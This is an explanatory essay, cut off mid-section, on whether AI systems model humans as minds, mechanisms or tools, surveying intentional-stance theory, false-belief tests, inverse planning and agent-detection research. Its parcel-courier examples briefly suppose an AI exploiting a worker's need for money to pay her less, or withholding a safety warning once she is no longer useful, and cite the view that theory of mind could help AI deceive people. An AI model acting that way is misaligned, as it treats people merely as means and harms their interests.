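# Whether AI systems could regard humans as machines or as extensions of themselves, and how they model humans as agents

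## What it means to regard a human as a mind, a machine or a tool

An AI system that deals with people can model a human as an agent with beliefs and goals, as a mechanism that turns certain inputs into certain outputs, or as an instrument for carrying out the system's own plans. The choice affects what the system can predict about people and may affect how it treats them. Most of the vocabulary for these differences comes from philosophy and from psychologists who studied chimpanzees, young children and the opinions of survey respondents.

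Suppose a user asks an AI agent (here, a language model with access to tools such as a browser and a payment account) to collect a parcel from a depot across town. The agent has no body, so it posts the errand on an odd-jobs website and pays a woman to do it.

The system could plan around the woman using only a statistical pattern, such as that errands posted before noon at this price usually end with a parcel at the door by three. This pattern leaves out what she wants and thinks, and the system could predict a vending machine in the same way. It could also treat her as a tool that fills the "collection" slot in a plan, which it instructs, checks on and replaces if it fails. A richer model would treat her as an agent with goals and beliefs. It could include that she took the job for the money, believes the depot shuts at six, and will probably give up if the queue threatens to make her late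 for a better-paid errand. Finally, the system could treat her as someone whose interests matter. If the steps at the depot are icy, the chance that she falls would count against sending her, even if a replacement could finish the errand just as quickly.

These four ways of regarding a person do not exclude one another, and a human dispatcher at a delivery firm probably uses all of them in a single morning. Viewing a person as a mechanism and viewing her as an agent are rival ways of predicting what she will do. "Instrument" describes her role in a plan, and a system can give her that role whichever way it predicts her. Whether her interests matter to the system depends on which outcomes its choices favour. So evidence that a system understands people well does not show whether it treats them as tools.

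"Regard" here means how a system represents and treats humans. The word does not imply that the system is conscious, or that it has an attitude towards anyone in the way a person does.

### Three ways of predicting a thing

Attempts to distinguish minds from machines usually start with Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do next.

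In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. In the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if the clock doesn't work as designed, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

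Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the thing ought to have, given its position in the world, and which desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett's example is a chess computer that will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would lead it to lose a rook, and it does not want that. By default, the predictor assumes that the thing believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor attributes a false belief only when something particular in the thing's history explains it. For instance, the woman collecting the parcel may wrongly believe that the depot shuts at six because she correctly believes that the website says so and has usually found the website reliable.

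Here, a "mechanism" is anything a system predicts from the physical stance or from fixed input-output rules, without appeal to goals (some papers say "device"). The physical stance is impractical for predicting a courier's errand across town. Fixed rules work well as long as the errand follows its usual course. The intentional stance is useful when something new happens. If the police close the street, the system may have no record of couriers facing that closure, but it can still infer that a courier who wants her fee and knows the area will probably walk around it.

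Taking the intentional stance towards something commits the predictor to very little. Dennett extended it to thermostats, clams and lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. He also defended a stronger thesis, that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense, though he admitted that his arguments for it had persuaded few people. A predictor can use the strategy successfully without accepting that thesis. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can speak of a car as having its own agenda while understanding that real mental states might require a brain. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) applies the same caution to machines, describing AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. An AI system could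 likewise take the intentional stance towards every human it meets simply because doing so improves its predictions.

The stance is more useful for some things than for others, and the notion of an agent helps explain why. An agent is something whose behaviour aims at goals and would change if its actions had different effects. If the woman hears that the parcel has gone to a different depot, she goes there instead. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, with a grain of sand in a current. The vacuum cleaner and the larva use what they detect to get something done, whereas the sand does not, even if it follows a similar path. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the environment and oneself,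 having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. On this view a vacuum cleaner is an agent that has these capacities to a low degree, and formal tests of agency are meant to draw an exact line between it and the sand.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

A being that takes the intentional stance towards others by representing their beliefs and desires has what psychologists call a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term and defined it as imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody observes these states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

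Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. They then let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could move it. She later paired a key with a man locked in a cage, and a burning wick with a man shivering beside a heater that wasn't working. Premack and Woodruff thought she understood what the man was trying to do, but they conceded that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, which would not require thinking about the man's mind.

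Premack and Woodruff also suspected that people interpret such a scene in terms of mental states first, and need training to describe it mechanically. On this view, an adult who describes the tape as a man jumping up and down with his arm extended towards some bananas has noticed his purpose and then left it out. They wrote that the ape "is not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist". Their conjecture was about primates, and it gives no reason to expect the same order in an artificial system, which might well begin with statistical regularities in behaviour and come to attribute beliefs and desires later or never.

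Successfully predicting what someone will do is weak evidence for a theory of mind. In an example from Bloom and German (2000), someone who knows there is chocolate in a basket sees another person searching for food, and may expect that person to look in the basket. The prediction is right, but it could be based entirely on where the chocolate is, not on what the other person believes. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a case in which the belief is false, so that predicting from the belief and predicting from the facts give different answers.

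Wimmer and Perner built a test on this idea in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used what became its best-known version. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at first, check that the child has followed and remembered the story. Every child in the study answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally's belief, 23 of 27 typically developing children (average age about four and a half) passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed both trials, each time pointing to where the marble actually was.

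Children develop theory of mind in stages. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children around the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right on false-belief tasks, typically in the preschool years. In North America and Europe, they first understand that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, then that someone may not know a fact, then that someone may believe something false, and finally that someone may hide what they feel. Chimpanzees seem to develop only some of these abilities. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs.

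An artificial system, too, could model only part of a person's mind. Suppose the depot moves the parcel to its back entrance after the woman has set out, and only the system receives the notice. A system that models her goal but not her beliefs will predict that she goes to the back entrance, since the parcel is there and she wants it. A system that also models her beliefs will predict that she queues at the front.

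### Agency and experience

When people credit something with a mind, they attribute more to it than beliefs and goals. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people see minds along a single scale from less to more. In 2,399 completed online surveys, respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a grown woman, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent would rather not harm.

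The researchers found two dimensions behind the ratings of eighteen capacities. The first, which they named Experience, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy. The second, Agency, accounted for 8 per cent and included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. The same entity can rate differently on the two, as when respondents rated God high on Agency and low on Experience.

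Agency and Experience also go with different moral judgements. Judgements of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with Agency (0.82) than with Experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with Experience (0.85) than with Agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connected this with an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged by others and whose interests count morally for their own sake.

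The figures describe how people perceive minds, not which things have them, and the correlations rest on only thirteen characters. Other psychologists have since argued that two dimensions are too few, and that people divide mental life into body, heart and mind. "Agency" in the survey also means more than being an agent in the sense given above, since a robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal but has little or no self-control or morality. And the respondents' ratings put desire, which the intentional stance requires, under Experience rather than Agency.

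Still, the result means we can't infer that a system which models a person well as an agent also represents that person as a moral patient. A system could rate the woman collecting the parcel as an excellent planner, rely on her judgement and blame her if the parcel comes late, yet give no weight to whether the errand leaves her cold and exhausted.

### Modelling, using and caring

People often confuse three things that a system might do with regard to human minds: model them, use that model when choosing its actions, and care about them. Caring, which here need not involve any feeling, means that the humans' interests count in the system's choices for their own sake, and not only because they help or hinder something else.

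A system can have a model of a person and fail to use it. The system with the notice from the depot might correctly answer that the woman thinks the parcel is at the front desk, then send her a cheerful message about her fee without mentioning the back entrance. Human adults who understand false beliefs also often fail to consider a speaker's point of view when they interpret what the speaker says. Baron-Cohen and colleagues noted that the four autistic children who passed their test still had social difficulties, as the diagnosis requires, and that social competence must depend on many things besides a theory of mind. Researchers who study language models call theory of mind "applied" when a system uses an inference about someone's mental state to choose or predict an action, rather than only to answer a question about that state.

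An agent can also use a model of another's mind without caring about that other's interests. Dennett remarked that the intentional stance helps people design better traps for animals, by reasoning about what the creature knows, likes and wants to avoid. The trapper needs an accurate model of the animal, but considers its interests only in order to catch it. Ward makes a similar point about AI systems, that a better theory of mind may help them cooperate with humans but may also help them deceive and manipulate humans. In the parcel case, a system that infers that the woman is short of money could use that to offer her less.

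Sarah's later tests support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems again with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", an acquaintance she showed no affection for. Her choices now included photographs of mishaps, such as the man lying on the floor with cement blocks on top of him. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and two times out of eight for Bill. In a later round with Bill alone, which controlled for her liking some photographs more than others, she chose a bad outcome ten times out of twelve, and nine of those ten matched the problem on the tape. If she understood what both men were trying to do, she did not want both of them to succeed. These results come from one animal choosing among pictures, however, and the experimenters could not rule out that she simply thought Bill was less competent.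 They added that she might never have inflicted such outcomes on the real man.

Kant held, as Ward recalls, that one must never treat other persons merely as a means to an end. The word "merely" is important because people use each other as means all the time. Anyone who pays for a delivery uses the courier as a means, and this is not wrong as long as the courier also matters to them apart from the delivery. Ward adds that treating others as persons requires understanding them as persons. A theory of mind is therefore necessary for that kind of respect, but not sufficient.

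It can be hard to tell from a system's behavior whether it cares about a person or is only using her, because looking after people often helps get the work done. A system that steers the woman away from the icy steps may do so because injured couriers deliver late. The difference should show when her welfare no longer affects the errand. Suppose she has handed over the parcel, the system has no further work for her, and it learns that the bridge on her way home is flooding. A system that was only using her would have no reason to warn her.

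## How a system can tell an agent from a mechanism

A system that hires a courier has to infer what she wants and believes from where she goes, how long she takes and what she writes back. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have developed mathematical models of this kind of inference, first to work out which goal someone has, and later whether something has goals at all.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

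The standard method is inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs by finding those that would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another. They compared it with vision, in which a visual system recovers a scene from an image, reversing what a graphics program does. Similarly, an observer recovers a goal from actions, reversing what a planner does.

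The observer first needs a forward model of how someone with a given goal would plan. Baker and colleagues used a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and each action's effects and cost or reward. In their mazes, a figure can step in any of eight directions or stay where it is. Staying put or taking a straight step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2. The costs stop once the figure reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational figure would take the shortest path.

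People don't always choose the best option, so the forward model also needs a rule that allows for mistakes. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is how well things will go for the person after taking it, given her goal. In the maze, it is the negative of the remaining cost of the journey. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. Suppose the courier can reach the depot by a route with a cost of 4 or one with a cost of 6. At β = 1 she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to take the first route as the second, so she takes it 88 per cent of the time. At β = 3 this rises to 99.8 per cent. When β is above zero, the worse a mistake is, the less often she makes it. Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational.

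Bayes' rule then turns the forward model around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Say the courier comes to a crossroads with the depot to the north and a café to the east, and the system considers the two destinations equally likely. If she wants the depot, she has an 88 per cent chance of turning north, and if she wants the café, a 12 per cent chance. She turns north, so the system now gives the depot a probability of 88 per cent. If she faces the same choice at the next crossroads and turns north again, this rises to 98 per cent. The inference also depends on her surroundings. If roadworks had blocked the road east, she would have gone north whichever place she wanted, and the system would have learned nothing about her destination from the turn.

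Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this, using animations of figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. In one experiment people judged the figure's goal while it was still moving, in another they judged it in hindsight, and in the last they predicted what the figure would do next. The researchers compared versions of the model that made different assumptions about goals, including one that let the goal change partway and another that allowed subgoals on the way to a final goal. They also tested a simple heuristic based on low-level motion cues. Each experiment included conditions in which these versions predicted different answers.

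They reported that inverse planning predicted people's judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy", and that people were flexible about the kinds of goal they considered. This is good evidence about how people interpret figures in mazes, but weaker evidence about how they interpret each other, because the mazes leave out most of what makes human behaviour hard to understand. For example, the model assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, so the model never had to infer what the figure believed.

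Infants may start to understand others' actions without representing their beliefs. Between six and twelve months old, they expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after the obstacles change, and they can infer the goal, the action or the surroundings from the other two. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presents an earlier version of the model that accounts for several of these inferences. But a system that deals with adults also needs to represent their mistaken beliefs about the world.

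Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the approach to infer together what someone wants, believes and can see. An invented example shows why it helps to infer these together. The courier walks past an open café, looks round the corner, turns back and goes into the café. Her path makes sense if she hoped to find a place she liked better, saw that it wasn't there and settled for the café, but not if she had wanted the café most and known about everything on the street. An observer can infer from her path both a desire for something that isn't in the scene and a belief that turned out to be false.

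An agent's goals can also concern other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied inverse planning to scenes with several agents, so that an observer could infer whether one figure was helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box.

### When a rule explains the behaviour as well as a goal

Inverse planning finds the goal that best explains an action, but it assumes there is a goal. An observer that applied it to a falling stone, with "the ground" among the possible goals, would conclude that the stone wanted to reach the ground. The observer therefore also has to compare the best explanation that uses goals with the best one that doesn't.

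Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out such a comparison. They call something a "device" when the observer describes it directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour is under each description, gives the two equal odds at the start, and applies Bayes' rule:

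P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The comparison is between two families of hypotheses. The probability of the observed behaviour under "agent" is an average over the possible goals, and its probability under "device" is an average over the possible rules. Averaging prevents either family from being favoured just because one of its hypotheses fits the behaviour. A family that could accommodate almost any behaviour assigns only a little probability to the behaviour that occurred.

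In an invented example, a figure on a grid moves two squares east until it meets a wall, then two squares north, then two squares east to a coloured marker. The walls make this the only shortest route to the marker. One hypothesis is that the figure follows the rule "goes east", and the other is that it takes the shortest route to its goal. To allow for error, each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.85 to the move it predicts and 0.05 to each of the three other moves.

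| Hypothesis | Each of the four steps east | Each of the two steps north | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes east | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.0013 |
| Takes the shortest route to its goal | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.377 |
| Goes east, but turns north at a wall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.377 |

The first two hypotheses predict the steps east equally well. Each step north is 17 times as probable under the goal as under the rule, so the two steps north favour the agent hypothesis by 289 to 1 (17²). If the observer started with even odds, it should now be more than 99 per cent confident that the figure is an agent.

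That calculation assumes the observer already knew which marker was the figure's goal. If five markers are equally likely to be the goal and only one fits the path, we have to divide the agent hypothesis's probability among the five. Its advantage then falls to 289 ÷ 5, or about 58, ignoring the small probability that the other goals give to the same path.

The last line of the table gives a better rule, which is to go east but turn north at a wall. This rule predicts all six steps, so it fits the path as well as the goal does. Compared with an agent hypothesis that has five possible goals, the path favors the new rule by five to one. But we chose the rule after seeing the path, so it should arguably share its probability with rules such as "turn south at a wall". If there were five such rules, equally likely and with only one that fits, the path would favor neither hypothesis. Either way,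 the observer cannot tell from six steps on one map whether the figure was trying to get anywhere.

Orseau and colleagues ran comparisons like this on a larger grid, with a moving triangle and four coloured balloons as possible goals. Under the device explanation, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored far higher. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the scores favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. The agent explanation also scored higher when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule was unlikely to get there at all.

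The triangle also followed walls, and someone watching it might say that it wanted to avoid them. But the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted its movements so well that there was no need to assume a purpose. When the moves were 100 random ones, neither explanation predicted them well, but the method still gave "device" a probability of 92 per cent. The set-up is limited because it allows only for agents and devices, so something that fits neither description well is still classed as one or the other.

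In the run most relevant to humans, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An observer who assumed that an agent keeps a single goal would have found the path extremely inefficient and preferred the device explanation. Once the observer allowed goals to change occasionally, it strongly favored the agent explanation. People often change their minds, and they have goals that an AI system may never have considered. A system with too short a list of human goals could therefore mistake a person for a mechanism, even if its calculations were correct.

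Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and available computing power. They point out a difficulty for an observer who considers every computable device and ignores computing time. Some of those devices are programs that contain a planner and a goal, so a device can reproduce any agent's behavior. Describing the agent as a device then adds at most the fixed length of the planning program to the description. They suggest counting computing time as well, which penalizes devices that contain a planner.

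### Changing what actions do

The comparison between agents and devices uses only what a thing does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this can mistake luck for purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and the simple goal "stop the water" then fits its position perfectly. They also note that the comparison reveals little when only a few behaviours are possible. If an observer sees only one choice between left and right, no description in terms of goals will be shorter than saying which way the thing went.

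Kenton and colleagues instead propose a test based on intervention. They count something as an agent if its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions in each situation, would change if its actions had different effects. Widening the pipe doesn't change the rock, so the rock is not an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75 per cent of the time, a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change will go left. It will also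 go left if they leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left.

For this test to work, the mouse has to know about the change. If the experimenters altered the ice for one trial without warning, even a clever mouse would go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine running many trials with the new arrangement and comparing the mouse's behavior once it has adapted.

The same kind of change separates the two explanations of the figure at the wall. Suppose we swap its controls, so that the action that used to move it north now moves it south, and let it try the course many times. If it follows the rule "turn north at a wall", it will keep choosing the old action and head south. If it wants the marker, it will learn to choose the other action. We could also move the marker instead of swapping the controls. The six original steps were equally probable under both hypotheses,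 but the hypotheses predict different behavior after these changes.

The method can also identify what an agent values for its own sake. The mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects where the mouse ends up, and it cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice. Experimenters can test whether an agent values something for its own sake by cutting the links from that thing to its effects, then checking whether the agent still responds to it. The case of the courier and the flooding bridge is such a test, because her safety can no longer affect the errand.

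Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available action after each change. The results also depend on which variables the observer includes in the model. If the model leaves out the real goal, the procedure will label something that leads to it as the goal.

The procedure fails in assistance games, which are especially relevant to AI systems that work with people. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without being told what they are, so it has to learn about them from what the human does. The procedure assigns choices to the same agent when they serve the same outcome, so it treats the human and the robot, who share a goal, as a single agent. An observer that relied on the procedure would therefore fail to separate a person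 from a perfectly helpful assistant. Kenton and colleagues describe this result as incorrect and hope to fix it, perhaps by using differences in what the human and the robot remember.

### A thermostat, a chess program, a company and a script

The two definitions often disagree, and the disagreements show what each of them measures.

Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" describe it about equally simply. Under the intervention test, it is more clearly not an agent, because it does not adapt. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have adapted by building a different thermostat if they had known that the heater cooled the room. Kenton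 and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and they think that simple agents in general get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

The two definitions can classify the same chess program differently. Orseau and colleagues discuss the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is entirely reactive, choosing moves without looking ahead, but it still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A chess network of this type would count as an agent for the same reason. It would not count as one under the intervention test once its training had finished. If we changed the rules so that the checkmated player wins, the finished network would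 still try to checkmate its opponent. Only the training process would adapt, by producing a different network. A chess program that calculates ahead from an editable list of rules would change its play as soon as we edited the list. So two programs could make identical moves in every ordinary game, and only one of them would be an agent under the intervention test.

Kenton and colleagues use a company as an example. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more or less sensitive to price, so it is an agent. Its past prices might not reveal this. In a standard economic model where a 1 per cent rise in price always reduces sales by 5 per cent, the most profitable price is 25 per cent above the cost of making one more unit. A firm that carefully maximises profit would then charge the same prices as one that adds 25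 per cent out of habit, so the price record would fit both explanations equally well. If customers became less sensitive, so that the same rise reduced sales by only 3 per cent, the best markup would increase to 50 per cent. The firm that maximises profit would raise its markup towards that level, while the other would keep adding 25 per cent.

Some call-centre workers read from a script. After a hundred calls, the rule "reads the next line" would predict such a worker's words almost perfectly, and no hypothesis about her goals could improve the prediction by much. A system that compared the two explanations using only her behaviour at work would probably classify her as a device. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and telling them is easy. But an experimenter could still misclassify the worker by changing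 the wrong consequence. If callers started hanging up after the second sentence, she might keep reading because her supervisor is listening and she wants to keep her job. If the supervisor announced a bonus for unscripted calls, she would probably put the script away.

The test can detect an agent only if it changes something that matters enough to affect what the agent does. So if a person doesn't adapt to a change, that is only weak evidence that she is a mechanism. She might not have heard about the change, or might not care about it.

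### People as programs

A system that only needs to predict the next sentence a worker will read from a call script can ignore why the worker reads it. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a prediction method on this idea. They argue that much of everyday life follows routines that don't need to be explained by beliefs and desires. A driver who sees someone at a crossing can assume the person will wait for the green light and then cross, without considering where they are headed.

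Their method, ROTE, gives a large language model a record of someone's behaviour and prompts it to write many short Python programs that could have produced that behaviour. ROTE weighs the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program gives the action it predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With four actions and ε = 0.15, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, as in the example of the figure at the wall. ROTE runs the most probable programs to predict what comes next, giving more weight to those that fit better. In one illustration, a household robot picks up a toy, which could be part of tidying the bedroom or of taking toys to the chairs in the living room. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, the program for taking toys to the chairs gets most of the weight.

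Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a neural network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and a version of inverse planning in which a language model suggested the possible goals and beliefs. They report that ROTE's predictions were up to 50 per cent more accurate than theirs. In a separate study, people controlled a figure in a grid world, and ROTE predicted their actions about as accurately as other people did.

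Some of this success was to be expected, because the method looks for programs and the researchers had written ten small programs to generate the behaviour in the main grid-world test. The household simulator and the human participants provide better evidence, since no short program written in advance produced those actions. Even so, moving blocks around a grid is much simpler than running errands across a town.

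The results also don't show that people are mechanisms in the sense of Orseau and colleagues. Some of the ten programs patrolled an area, but others searched for efficient routes in order to find every green block. "Take the toys to the chairs" is close to a goal. A program can contain a planner, so describing a person as a program leaves open whether she has goals. The practical difference is that the program leaves out some behavior, such as what the courier will do when the police close a street.

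### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

Even if a system has established that someone is an agent, it cannot determine her goals from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which represents how much she values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that R and p produce together.

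Suppose the courier always takes the fastest route. She may be rational and want to be fast (goal R), or she may be anti-rational, wanting to be slow (goal −R) but always picking the option that is worst for that goal. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of each action depends only on β × value, so reversing the sign of both β and the value leaves every probability unchanged.

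More data about a person's behaviour will not help identify her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, and they show that any reward function is still compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable planner. Interventions do not help on their own either, because the fast courier and the anti-rational one would respond identically to a closed street. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* can identify goals because it assumes that agents choose what is best for them, which rules out the anti-rational explanation.

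An observer guided only by Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation, would have no reason to see a person as an agent rather than a mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because it only adds two minus signs. Some much stranger explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person has no preferences and just behaves as she does, which in effect describes her as a mechanism. Another is that she wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs. That might be true of a dancer, but it is a poor account of a courier standing in a queue.

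The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language for measuring simplicity, and nobody has a settled definition of one. The claim that a sensible account of human preferences is more complex than the strange ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail a sensible account would need. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods changes after they think about the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to specify how strongly this affects each person and each product.

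People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that no amount of observation could provide, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer people's preferences too.

We can rule out the courier who wants to be slow by assuming only that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. Ordinary bias is harder to deal with. Suppose she regularly takes a longer road past a bakery. She may enjoy the smell, or she may have misjudged the distance years ago and never checked. An observer that treats her as Boltzmann-rational expects large mistakes to be rare and unsystematic, so it becomes more confident that she likes the road each time she takes it. Researchers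 have found that assuming noisy rationality can mislead an observer in this way, because human errors are often systematic.

If the system only has to predict her route, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. The difference becomes serious when the system tries to help her, because a system that had settled on −R would try to make her late. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the system assumes nothing about the planner, its choices will be at least half as bad as its worst possible mistake under some possible reward function.

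One way around this is to train a system on cases where someone already knows an agent's beliefs and desires. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 places to visit, in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and beliefs about which places are open. All the places are open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

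One neural network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten of her earlier walks. It combines these with five recent walks to estimate her beliefs. If she used to visit a place often but has recently stayed away, she may believe it has closed. The network then predicts her destination using only the estimated desires and beliefs and the part of the current walk it has seen. This restriction lets researchers change one of the estimates and see how the prediction changes, without retraining the network. For example, they can predict where she would go if she thought a certain place was closed. A network trained only to predict destinations gives them no direct way to do this.

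The network predicted destinations better than networks not trained on beliefs and desires. It performed about as well as a network that had this training but did not have to base its prediction on the estimates, so making the model editable seems not to have reduced accuracy much. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's desires with those for a different type of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to suitable places. When they changed her beliefs so that a place was closed, the network gave that place a lower probability, though they describe the overall effect as complex. Their approximate upper limit on performance was Bayesian inverse planning with a Boltzmann rule, which fits this town well because the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path to their goals.

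The network could learn to estimate beliefs because the simulator supplied the correct answers during training. Records of real people's movements do not include their beliefs, so a network trained on such records might learn only habits that tend to accompany a belief.

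## Whether a mind that could predict us fully would see only machines

Training on beliefs and desires helped the network in the simulated town predict where pedestrians would go. If a much more powerful system could calculate from physics alone where the courier will be at three o'clock, it would seem to have no reason to think of her as someone who believes or wants anything, and it might conclude that she is only a machine.

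### Nozick's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett discussed a thought experiment that he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians far more intelligent than humans come to Earth and understand how humans work, much as engineers understand thermostats. An engineer may say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, but she doesn't need to, because she knows how it works. On Wall Street, the Martians see vast numbers of subatomic particles instead of brokers and bids, and they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index.

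Nozick's case was an objection to Dennett's thesis that anything the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer. If the Martians never need the stance, humans seem to be believers only in the eyes of observers as limited as themselves. The case also suggests an argument about what a superintelligent AI system would make of people. Dennett doesn't set it out in this form, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

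1. Humans are physical mechanisms.
2. A strong enough predictor could therefore predict them without any talk of beliefs and desires.
3. If a predictor can do without such talk about something, that thing has no mind.
4. So humans have no minds, and a strong enough predictor would see this.

Dennett accepts that humans are physical mechanisms. He calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that prediction from physics always works in principle, quantum complications aside. People who believe in an immaterial soul would reject this premise. But the premise shows less than it seems to, because "mechanism" here means only something that obeys physical laws. A chess computer is a mechanism in this sense, and its opponents still do best by asking what it is trying to do.

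### What it costs to predict people from physics

The claim that a strong enough predictor would not need to attribute beliefs and desires is easiest to check in a world with very simple physics. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now: with exactly three it will be on, with exactly two it will stay as it is, and with any other number it will be off. This rule is the world's only physics and every cell is visible, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's future perfectly.

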